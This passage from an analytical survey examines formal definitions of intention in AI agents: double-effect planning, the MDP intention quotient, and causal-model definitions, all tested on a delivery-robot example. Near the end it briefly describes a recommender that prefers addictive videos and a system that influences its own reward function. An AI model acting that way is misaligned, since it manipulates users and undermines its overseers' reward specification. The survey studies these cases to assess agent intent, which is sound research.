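- No fact in the goal is bad.
- No bad fact that holds at the end is a means to the goal.
- The values of all the facts that hold at the end add up to more than zero.

In the lever case, the five survivors count for 5 and the one death for −1, so the plan totals 4 and passes. Pushing the man gives the same total but violates two conditions, because the model treats pushing as bad in itself and because his death is a means to saving the five. If the delivery is worth 10, the spill −1 and everything else 0, the robot's plan totals 9 and passes. The modeller must leave out the action cost of 0.5 for opening the door, because entering it as a moral value would make opening doors wrong in itself.

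The last condition roughly approximates the traditional requirement that the good be great enough to justify the harm. It tests the total value of the final state, not the difference the plan makes. Suppose three people are in danger, each worth 1 alive and −1 dead, and a rescuer can save only one. The total after the rescue is −1, so the condition forbids the rescue.

This version also leaves out a requirement of the traditional doctrine. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Without that requirement, a robot that could easily steer round the bucket is still permitted to knock it over.

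Lindner and colleagues compare double effect with five other principles and work out how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan against each.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Deliver the parcel | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it is bad in itself | yes | no | yes | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | the agent could not have reached a better final state | yes | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
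| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not prevent any harm that holds at the end | no | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no alternative would prevent any harm that holds at the end | no | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm that holds at the end is a means to the goal | yes | no | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions above | yes | no | yes | co-NP-complete |

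A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check quickly, whereas NP requires such evidence for every "yes" answer. Here the answer is "no" if the plan uses a harm as a means. The evidence is a set of deletions that makes the goal fail, and running the plan once with those deletions confirms it. Finding such a set may take much longer, since a harm that *k* actions produce has 2ᵏ sets of deletions. The robot knocks over the bucket only once, so checking the spill takes just one extra run.

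To prove that checking whether a plan does no harm is hard, Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that encodes a logical formula. The plan has one action for each variable in the formula, and keeping or skipping an action sets its variable to true or false. The harm goes away only if the formula is true. A fast method for checking every plan would therefore also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

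The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are harder to check because checking them means comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which is as hard as finding a plan in the first place. Double effect is easier to check only because this version omits the requirement that the harm be unavoidable. Checking whether the robot could have delivered the parcel without the spill would require solving another planning problem.

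### A broader meaning of "side effect"

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use "side effect" for any change that the goal doesn't mention. In this sense, the open door and the robot's new position are side effects too. Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge in an earlier version, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, that such side effects are often causally necessary for achieving the goal.

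They are concerned with incomplete goals, as when a robot breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. The broad meaning is sensible for that purpose. A robot that tries to leave things as it found them will close the door behind it without anyone having to work out what the open door was for. They also propose counting the goals that a plan prevents other agents from achieving, so the spill would matter more if it kept a nurse's trolley out of the ward.

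The open door was still a means, even if the agent closes it afterwards. But the principle against instrumental harm covers only harms that still hold at the end of the plan, so an agent could use a harm as a means and then repair it without violating the principle. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to add a permanent fact recording that the harm occurred.

### What extensions can add

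Some of the classical assumptions are easy to drop. Exogenous actions, such as the tram's, already let the world change without the agent. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) describes PDDL+, a planning language that also includes events and continuous processes, such as a battery running down.

Soft goals represent how much an agent wants each fact to be true. A soft goal is a fact that has value to the agent but that the plan doesn't have to achieve. The best plan has the highest score, which is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. If the delivery is worth 10, an upright bucket is worth 1, and opening the door costs 0.5, delivering the parcel scores 9.5 and staying put scores 1.

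*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) shows that an ordinary planner with action costs can handle soft goals. The method turns each soft goal into a compulsory one. At the end of the plan, the planner either "collects" the goal at no cost, if the desired fact holds, or "forgoes" it at a cost equal to the goal's value, if the fact doesn't hold. In the paper's experiments, one ordinary planner solved 78 of 180 translated problems, while the best specialised planner solved 71 of the originals.

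The translation preserves the ranking of plans but not the difference between means and side effects. The translated delivery plan ends with a step that forgoes the upright bucket, and this step is possible only if the bucket is not upright. Deleting the spill blocks that step, so a compulsory goal fails and the deletion test counts the spill as a means. The test should therefore be applied before translation.

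Costs are also a popular way to make planners behave ethically. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a language model turns principles such as privacy into rules for a particular problem. The user edits and ranks the rules, which then become action costs for a classical planner. But a cost on a harm is the same whether the harm is a means or a side effect, so costs alone can't express double effect.

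Classical planning also does little to model commitment. When a plan fails, a planner normally plans again, as *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (2023) notes. The robots in that work instead keep a fixed set of committed actions and replan only what comes after them. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) describes a form of replanning that penalizes new plans for breaking commitments that other agents rely on.

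*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) more directly answers Bratman's question about when to reconsider. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best policy is to repair a damaged plan if the damage has not spread beyond a certain depth, and otherwise to replan or give up the goal. Stability can be valuable enough that an agent should keep a repaired plan even when a new one would be better.

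None of this stops the robot when the ward cancels, because its plan still works. Somebody has to change the goal, or reduce the value of a soft one to zero. *Offline Goal Reasoning with Norms* describes a system that selects its own goals, but it derives them from norms that somebody has to supply. The given goal matters even more to an investigator, because it determines whether the spill counts as an end. If "bucket = knocked over" were part of the goal, the spill would be an end, even though the robot could make exactly the same movements. If a trained system had no written goal, the investigator would have to infer one from its behaviour before applying the deletion test.

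Probability requires a larger change, because a classical plan must guarantee its goal. If putting the parcel down can fail, the robot's three actions are no longer a plan in this sense. One could still adapt the test by asking whether a deletion lowers the chance of success. Without the open door, the chance of delivery falls from 0.9 to 0, while without the spill it stays at 0.9. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, identify the assumption of certainty as a limitation of Lindner and colleagues' method, and base their own account of ethical planning on MDPs.

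## Where is the intention in a Markov decision process?

An MDP can represent the delivery's one-in-ten chance of failure, which the classical planning model had to leave out. But it replaces the goal and the plan with a reward function and a policy, and neither of these is obviously an intention.

### Solving the delivery example

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the agent moves to state s′ if it takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) the expected reward for taking that action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy at a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following the policy from that state on.

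The highest achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the best action is the one with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later value.

The delivery robot must choose an action in two states: in the corridor with the door closed, and there with the door open. Staying put ends the task with no reward, and so does walking into the closed door. Going through the open doorway also ends the task, with an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Since the task never takes more than two steps, γ can be 1.

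| State | Action | Reward now | Value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed | open the door | −0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Door closed | go, or stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door open | go through | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Door open | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A standard method called value iteration finds these numbers by setting every value to 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. After one pass, the open-door state is worth 8, but opening the door is still worth −0.5. The next pass uses the 8, so opening the door is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, the same figure as before.

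The best policy is to open the door if it is closed and go through if it is open. The open-door state has a higher value than the starting state, although an open door brings no reward in itself. This difference in value is the only sign in the solution that the open door is a means to an end.

### A policy commits the agent to nothing

Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, call an agent that follows a policy a "simple reflex agent". The planning task in the previous section had four variables with two values each, giving 16 combinations, of which the plan passes through four. A policy for the same task needs an entry for all 16, including those in which the robot is already in the ward and the door is closed, and no entry is labelled "destination".

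Suppose the ward cancels the delivery. The modeller can add a variable for whether the ward still wants the parcel, and set the reward for an unwanted delivery to 0. With the door open and the delivery cancelled, going through the doorway is worth −1, so the robot stays put. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent would also stop, but it would do so by dropping its intention, and the robot had none to drop. If the modeller leaves the variable out, the robot continues with the delivery.

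The robot would also change course for an improvement of 0.01. Bratman's theatregoer sticks with the play partly to avoid thinking again, but an agent that has already computed its policy only has to look up the next action.

Even in simple tasks, people don't behave like agents that maximise reward in an MDP. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had participants steer a figure across a map to one of two equally desirable restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions. When an unexpected drift made their original choice the worse one, participants tended to persist with it. They also avoided paths that kept both options open, and they committed to a distant destination before reaching a nearer one. The MDP agents did none of these things.

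The first difference arises because a policy that depends only on the current state prescribes the same action whichever restaurant the agent was heading for a moment ago. A designer could include the current destination in the state, but a reward maximiser would still switch unless switching carried a penalty.

An investigator might hope to find the intention in the values instead. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show that this can fail. In their example, an agent chooses between two routes, and the best outcome on each earns a reward of 2. Both choices have the value 2, so the values don't reveal which future the agent expects. Their remedy is to keep a second record during training, of how often the agent expects to visit each state, and to update it whenever the values change. Multiplying the expected visits by the rewards then gives back the values.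 For the delivery robot, such a record would amount to one door opening, 0.9 deliveries and one spill:

1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = 7.5.

Yau and colleagues call this the agent's intended outcome. But the record also includes the spill, with a higher expected count than the delivery. The record shows what the agent expects to happen, which is useful for debugging, but not which of these events the agent is trying to bring about.

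### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, leave rewards and values out and work from the policy. The investigator names an outcome, defined as a set of states, such as all those in which a car has hit a pedestrian. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes three probabilities of reaching that set from a given state. P_policy is the probability under the agent's own policy, while P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The *intention quotient* is

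(P_policy − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The quotient is 1 if the agent makes the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if it makes the outcome as unlikely as possible. The denominator, P_max − P_min, is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the agent's choices can change the probability of the outcome.

For an agent with perfect knowledge, Cano Córdoba and colleagues would require a quotient of exactly 1, much as Simari and Parsons did in a later mapping between BDI intentions and optimal policies. Real agents fall short of this, and Cano Córdoba notes in a 2025 thesis that an agent may, for example, be balancing an intended outcome against other goals. The investigator therefore sets two thresholds. A quotient at or above the upper one is evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient at or below the lower one is evidence of non-intentional behaviour, provided in both cases that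 the scope reaches a minimum. This minimum avoids a problem in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where any robot that believes the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal. No policy affects the sunrise, so the scope is 0 and there is no verdict.

The investigator can also exclude some policies from the comparison. A car that never moves is unlikely to hit anyone, so including that policy would lower P_min and raise the quotient of any driver whose policy falls short of P_max. Ordinary drivers would then look more intent on a collision than they are.

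To assess a sequence of states, called a *trace*, the method averages the scope over its states. It also averages the quotient, weighting each state by its scope. This weighted average equals the sum of P_policy − P_min along the trace divided by the sum of P_max − P_min.

### A car hits a pedestrian

In the paper's case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the view, and part of the road was slippery. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crossing and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

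Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the thresholds for the quotient at 0.25 and 0.75 and the minimum scope at 0.5. On the original trace, the quotient was 0.73, just below the upper threshold, but the scope was only 0.18. On a slippery road with a blocked view, the car could do little to change the outcome, so the method gave no verdict.

When this happens, the method generates counterfactual traces, in which similar events take place under different conditions. Here it varied the slippery stretch, the truck, and how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car. It added five traces at a time:

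| Traces | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, both figures were high enough for the method to find evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

They then compared three drivers. The one just described ended with a quotient of 0.86 in this comparison. Another reached 0.14 after 26 traces, which is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The third was still at 0.53 at the method's limit of 100 traces, so it got no verdict.

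These results match how the drivers were built. According to Cano Córdoba's thesis, the driver with 0.86 was programmed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the one with 0.53 ignored the pedestrian, and the one with 0.14 was cautious. Cano Córdoba suggests reading a middling quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence. The match is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers made up both the drivers and the accident, and Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". Nobody has yet checked whether people would judge the three drivers the same way.

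Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Read literally, this definition includes a pedestrian 50 metres straight ahead of the car, so the "or" is presumably a slip for "and".

A more general concern is that the method tests the driver only in states that can lead up to a crash, because the original trace ended in a collision and every counterfactual trace must too. Bad luck doesn't count against the driver, since the quotient depends on probabilities and not on what happened, but a driver that is careful nearly everywhere and has one blind spot would be judged mostly on the blind spot. The thesis also defines the quotient for any set of states, such as all those near a wall, which would allow a broader sample.

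### The spill scores as high as the delivery

The delivery robot's policy gives these results at its starting state:

| Outcome | P_policy | P_min | P_max | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel delivered | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bucket knocked over | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery attempted but failed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The end, the means and the side effect all have a quotient of 1, and the spill has a larger scope than the delivery. Even failure has a quotient of 1, because the robot can fail only if it tries. The scope for failure is too small here to support a verdict. But if the chance of failure were 0.8, the trip would still be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot would still go, and the scope for failure would be 0.8.

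Adjusting the thresholds cannot solve this problem. A vandal robot might get no reward for deliveries and a reward of 1 for knocking over the bucket. Opening the door still has a reward of −0.5, so the trip has a net reward of 0.5 and the vandal makes it. The two robots have the same policy in this model, so any measure that uses only the policy must give the same result for both.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues could reply that counterfactual scenarios are meant to handle this case. If the doorway were wide enough to steer round the bucket for a penalty of 0.2, the delivery robot would do so, because the spill carries a penalty of 1, but the vandal would still hit the bucket. The delivery robot's quotient for the spill would then drop to 0, while its quotient for the delivery would stay at 1.

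This is a good reply, but somebody has to think of the wider doorway and include it in the model. The method as described might also never test it, because it generates counterfactuals only when the original trace is inconclusive. On a successful trip, the robot passes through three states: door closed, door open, and finished. The scope for the spill is 1, 1 and 0, which averages 0.67. With the thresholds from the car study, that is enough to conclude immediately that the robot spilled the water intentionally. An investigator would need to run the counterfactuals even after a positive result. Three traces with a wide doorway would bring the average quotient down to 0.25, which is low enough for the opposite verdict.

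The result also depends on the penalty for steering round the bucket. If the penalty were 1.5, the delivery robot would knock the bucket over, though it would want the spill no more than before. So avoiding the spill when the penalty for doing so is small is good evidence that the robot wasn't aiming for it, but a robot that fails to avoid the spill may only have faced too large a penalty.

The wide doorway separates ends from everything else, but it doesn't separate means from side effects. If the robot had a second entrance without a door, it would leave the original door closed. The quotient for "door open" would then fall to 0, as it did for the spill, even though on the original trip the open door was a means and the spill was a side effect. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what the outcome contributed to the choice the robot actually made.

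### Models, policies and beliefs

Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method has three main limits. It needs a correct model of everything relevant to the scenario, which often doesn't exist. It also needs the agent's policy in that model. If the agent is a neural network, somebody must first translate its behaviour into a policy, at least for the states that matter.

*Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) estimates both the policy and the environment's responses from observed behaviour, so it doesn't need access to either. It applies this method to agents playing a cooperative cooking game and to recordings of human drivers. A person first proposes what the agent might desire, and the method then estimates how likely the agent is to achieve it from each state. The problem in the table above need not arise, because nobody would propose the spill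 as the robot's desire, but the method then relies on a person to distinguish desired outcomes from side effects.

The remaining limit is that the method doesn't represent the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba's thesis gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80. In slow zones it accelerates to 80, and the method would find evidence that it speeds intentionally, even though it is only trying to drive at the limit. The thesis defends this verdict by arguing that the fault is systematic and that, for other road users, the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That may justify holding the manufacturer responsible, but it isn't a reason to say that the car intended to speed. The distinction would matter to a court that treats deliberate harm as worse than negligence.

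The training records proposed by Yau and colleagues could supply some of what is missing. They trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. Its record showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, which explained why it stopped early. This overestimate is close to a false belief. But developers have to keep such a record during training, so an investigator can't produce one after an accident.

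### Commitment along a trace

The 2023 paper suggests that the intention quotient can measure commitment, and Cano Córdoba's thesis turns this into a definition. An agent is committed to an outcome along a trace if, from some state onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, with probabilities in place of beliefs.

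As written, the definition is too easy to satisfy. "From some state onwards" can mean from the last state. If the trace ends in the outcome, the outcome is certain in that state and the condition on the quotient no longer applies. Every driver on a trace that ends in a collision, including the cautious one, would therefore count as committed to the collision. Requiring the outcome to be still uncertain in the starting state would fix this.

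The repaired definition would still require only that the agent kept heading for the outcome. Someone who still heads for the farther restaurant after being blown off course would satisfy it, but so would a reward maximiser that walks to the nearer restaurant on a calm day and would have turned round if a gust of wind had blown it off course.

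## How do causal models define acting with an intention?

The delivery robot and the vandal robot have the same policy, but one goes through the doorway to deliver a parcel and the other to knock over a bucket. Causal definitions of intention try to capture this difference by considering whether the agent would still prefer its action if it could have a given outcome anyway. This requires a model in which we can change a single fact and work out what follows.

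### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which determines its value from other variables. The exceptions are exogenous variables, which have no equation and represent luck and background conditions. A complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables is called a *setting*. The delivery example needs five equations, in which 1 means yes and 0 means no:

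```
door      = opens
through   = goes × door
spill     = through
delivered = through × luck
utility   = 10 × delivered − spill − 0.5 × opens
```

The robot's decision fixes "opens" and "goes". Luck is 1 with probability 0.9, so there are two settings, and a trip through the doorway ends in a delivery in only one of them.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing the first equation with "door = 1" describes a world in which the door is open whatever the robot does. If the robot then goes without opening the door, it gets through, and its expected utility is 8, the value of the open-door state in the MDP. Observing an open door in the original model is evidence that the robot chose to open it, but after the intervention an open door is no longer evidence about the robot's choice.

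The deletion test from classical planning removes an outcome from the chosen plan. The causal definitions instead guarantee the outcome under the alternatives and test whether one of them is then just as good as the chosen one.

### Louis's bomb

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who is keeping him from an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's death, and −200 to going to jail.

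Suppose the bomb is sure to kill both and the risk of jail is 10%. Planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and walking away is worth 0. If Rufus were going to die anyway, walking away would be worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb. If Sibella were going to die anyway, walking away would still be worth 0, so he would still plant it. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

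Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to him. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If either death were certain anyway, walking away would be worth only 50, so he would still plant the bomb. A test that looked at one death at a time would conclude that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore apply the test to sets of variables. An agent *intends to affect* the variables in a set S by doing *a* if

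expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with S fixed at the values that *a* would give it,

and no smaller set within S also satisfies this. With both deaths fixed, walking away is worth 100, so Louis intends to affect both. The requirement that S be minimal keeps side effects out. In the first version, the set containing both deaths also satisfies the inequality, but Rufus's death is enough by itself.

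A second definition specifies which value of the variable the agent is after, which the first leaves open. An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, considers the value possible, and would do at least as well with it as with any other possible value. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and a cure is the best possible outcome, so the surgeon intends the cure even if the patient dies. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), which adapts the definition to cover foreseen side effects, also points out that an intended outcome need not occur. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "intends" sounds wrong when success is unlikely. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win, but it would be strange to say that they intend to.

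### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

The first definition compares the action with a *reference set* of alternatives, which the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain why this set shouldn't always include everything the agent could have done. Suppose Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1 to run, so he chooses the first, which is worth 8, over the second, which is worth 6. If the 5 schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and he would switch to it. Guaranteeing the schools is enough to change his choice, so under the definition he intends to support the schools but not the clinics. That seems wrong, since he cares about both equally. If the only alternative in the set is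 to do nothing, his choice changes only when both the schools and the clinics are guaranteed, so he intends to support both.

What an agent intends also depends on which variables the model uses. In a variant of the trolley problem, the sidetrack loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. This is the problem of closeness, which also arises for the planning test, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model.

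Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also report a case that Sander Beckers suggested. A student studies and gets good grades, which lead to a job. Studying has a utility of −1, and the grades and the job are worth 10 each, so the total is 19. If the job were guaranteed without the grades, not studying would be worth 10, less than the 19 from studying. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. So the grades alone form a minimal set, and by the definition the student doesn't intend to get the job, although it accounts for half the benefit. They repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring and attaching the value of the grades to that. The minimal set then contains both the accomplishment and the job, so the student intends both. The repair is awkward because a modeller has to know the right answer to see that a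 variable is missing.

### From variables to outcomes in a setting

Ward and colleagues build on the first of these definitions and replace the second. They use structural causal influence models and reach their definition in three steps.

In the first step, an agent counts as intending an outcome if another action would have been just as good as the one it took, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend the loss of the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

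Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the second step allows an action to have several reasons. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and also ends up on a mailing list. If each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, donating is worth 3 overall. Keeping the money would be worth 2 if she got one of the benefits anyway, and 4 if she got any two. She would therefore need at least two guaranteed benefits to prefer keeping the money. Each benefit belongs to such a minimal pair, so she intends all three, but she doesn't intend to join the mailing list because it belongs to none.

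The third step is new. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks its direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy didn't intentionally send it there. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in chosen settings and require the set of settings to be minimal as well. Their full condition is that, for some alternative policy π̂,

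E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would be under π in the settings W].

Here π is the agent's policy, U is its total utility, Y is a set of variables, and W lists the settings in which each variable is fixed. If no smaller Y or W meets the condition, the agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of Y in those settings. As written, the definition compares π with one alternative at a time. Daniel therefore intends to support both schools and clinics as long as doing nothing is one of the alternatives, even if the second programme is also available.

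Ward and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a system that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive, and otherwise only what matches their taste. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible result for the system, but its choice of video doesn't affect how likely it is. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends to affect the user's watching, and the best value of that variable is "asleep with the app running". The definition therefore implies that the system intends the one result it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice of video.

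The new definition reverses both answers. When the user is awake, the system would have no reason to prefer addictive videos if the user were guaranteed to watch anyway, so it intentionally causes the watching. When the user is asleep, guaranteeing that result changes nothing, so a minimal set of settings leaves this one out, and the system does not intentionally cause the watching.

This is an improvement, although the criticism depends on how the user is described. If the model records only whether a video is playing, then under the 2018 definition the system intends it to play, which is reasonable enough. But that definition still can't distinguish evenings when the system made a difference from evenings when it didn't. The student's job remains a problem for both definitions. In the original model, which involves no chance, the grades also count as intended under Ward and colleagues'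 condition, and the job does not.

### The delivery robot's reasons

Opening the door and going is worth 7.5 to the delivery robot. An outcome can explain this choice only if guaranteeing that outcome would make one of the alternatives worth at least 7.5.

| Guaranteed outcome | Best alternative | Its expected utility | Does the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay, or go without opening | 0 | – |
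| Delivery, whenever it would have occurred | stay | 9 | yes |
| Door open | go without opening | 8 | yes |
| Bucket knocked over | stay, or go without opening | −1 | no |

In the second row, the delivery is worth 9 rather than 10 because guaranteeing it means copying the outcome under the robot's own policy, which fails one time in ten. For the spill, we should also check larger sets that include it. Staying is worth 8 when both the delivery and the spill are guaranteed, which is more than 7.5, but guaranteeing the delivery alone is enough. Adding the spill to a set never improves an alternative, because the robot dislikes the spill and nothing useful depends on it.

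In this case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the answers most people would give. It also distinguishes between the two robots that shared a policy. For the vandal, which values only the spill, the trip is worth 0.5. If the spill were guaranteed, staying would be worth 1, so the vandal intends the spill. If the delivery were guaranteed, staying would be worth 0, so the vandal would still make the trip and does not intend the delivery.

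But the result depends on knowing the utilities, just as the planning test depended on knowing the goal. We can use the definition to work out the robot's intentions only if we already have a complete account of what it values and believes.

### When the delivery fails

The table guaranteed the open door in both settings. Ward and colleagues also require the set of settings to be minimal, so we have to check whether a smaller set would be enough.

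Suppose the door is guaranteed to be open only in the setting where the delivery will succeed. If the robot goes without opening the door, nine times out of ten it gets through, delivers the parcel and knocks over the bucket, for a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. Otherwise, the door is closed and nothing happens. The expected utility is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is higher than 7.5. It is also higher than the earlier 8, because the robot no longer knocks over the bucket on trips that fail.

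So the minimal set of settings contains only the one in which the delivery succeeds. If the delivery fails, then by this definition the robot did not intentionally open the door, even though it made the same movements for the same reason and the door was open before chance affected the outcome.

This conflicts with one of Ashton's requirements for algorithmic intent, that intent should not depend on success. Ward and colleagues argue that they satisfy it because their definition uses the agent's own model of the world rather than the world itself. That covers an agent whose model is wrong, but not one that is right about the odds and unlucky, because the definition assesses intention in a particular setting, which includes how chance events turn out. Under this definition, a surgeon who opens a patient's skull would not have done so intentionally if the patient then dies.

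The requirement also makes sense legally. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which someone acts with the intention of causing a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. None of these conditions depends on what happens afterwards. Duff also proposed a "test of failure", which is whether the action would have been a failure without the result. The robot's trip would have been a failure without an open door, whether or not the parcel arrived.

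A simple repair is to separate acting with an intention from intentionally causing a result. One could say that the robot acted *with the intention* of opening the door if it intentionally causes the door to be open in at least one setting that it considers possible. This depends only on its beliefs and values at the time. Whether it *intentionally caused* a result on a particular day would be a separate question, and the examples of the sleeping user and the stray submarine concern that question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly distinguish judgements about an agent's reasons beforehand from judgements about what it went on to cause. But even with this repair, the robot's opening of the door on an unlucky day doesn't count as intentional, which still seems wrong.

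### Causes and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's definition of actual cause, which can count an event as a cause even if a backup would have produced the same effect. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. Her throw was surely a cause, though it fails the simplest test, that the effect would not have happened without it. Halpern's definition lets us hold some facts as they actually were when we test for a cause. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter.

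They derive from the theorem that an agent never intentionally causes something that would have happened whatever it did. The theorem is sound, but this corollary is too strong. Suppose Billy throws if Suzy doesn't, so the bottle shatters either way. Suzy earns 10 if it shatters without Billy throwing, and a throw costs her 1, so throwing is worth 9 to her. Not throwing would be as good only if we guaranteed both that the bottle shatters and that Billy doesn't throw. By the definition, she therefore intentionally causes the bottle to shatter. That is plausible, but the corollary rules it out. Its proof leaves out the step of holding other facts fixed. The sleeping-user example is unaffected, because the set there contains a single outcome.

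The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended. Bob's graph has a path from the fire through the insurance payment to his utility, but none from Alice's car to his utility. This graphical result and the one on actual causation both assume that each variable has its own exogenous variable and that these exogenous variables are independent of one another.

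The criterion can rule out an intention without any numbers, but it can't establish one. In the delivery example, a path runs from the decision through the spill to utility, because the robot loses 1 unit of utility when the bucket falls. The vandal has the same paths through the spill, but only the vandal intends the spill.

The same paths appear in earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. *Agent Incentives* (2021) says that an optimal agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if being able to set that variable separately from the other effects of its decision would change its utility. Ward and colleagues present the shared criterion as evidence that their definition captures means, which the AI safety literature calls instrumental goals. However, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending the outcome it causes. The delivery robot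 has such an incentive on the state of the bucket, because if it could set that state separately, it would keep the bucket upright and gain 1. It does not intend to knock the bucket over, since an intention has to explain the choice the agent made and the incentive indicates only that the agent would care about controlling the variable.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that even instrumental control incentives are too narrow a concept for some purposes. A system that can change the reward function it is supposed to serve may do so as an accidental by-product of optimising something else, in which case it has no instrumental control incentive. The paper proposes a notion of an incentive to influence that includes these cases, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent the influence.

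### Intention without access to beliefs

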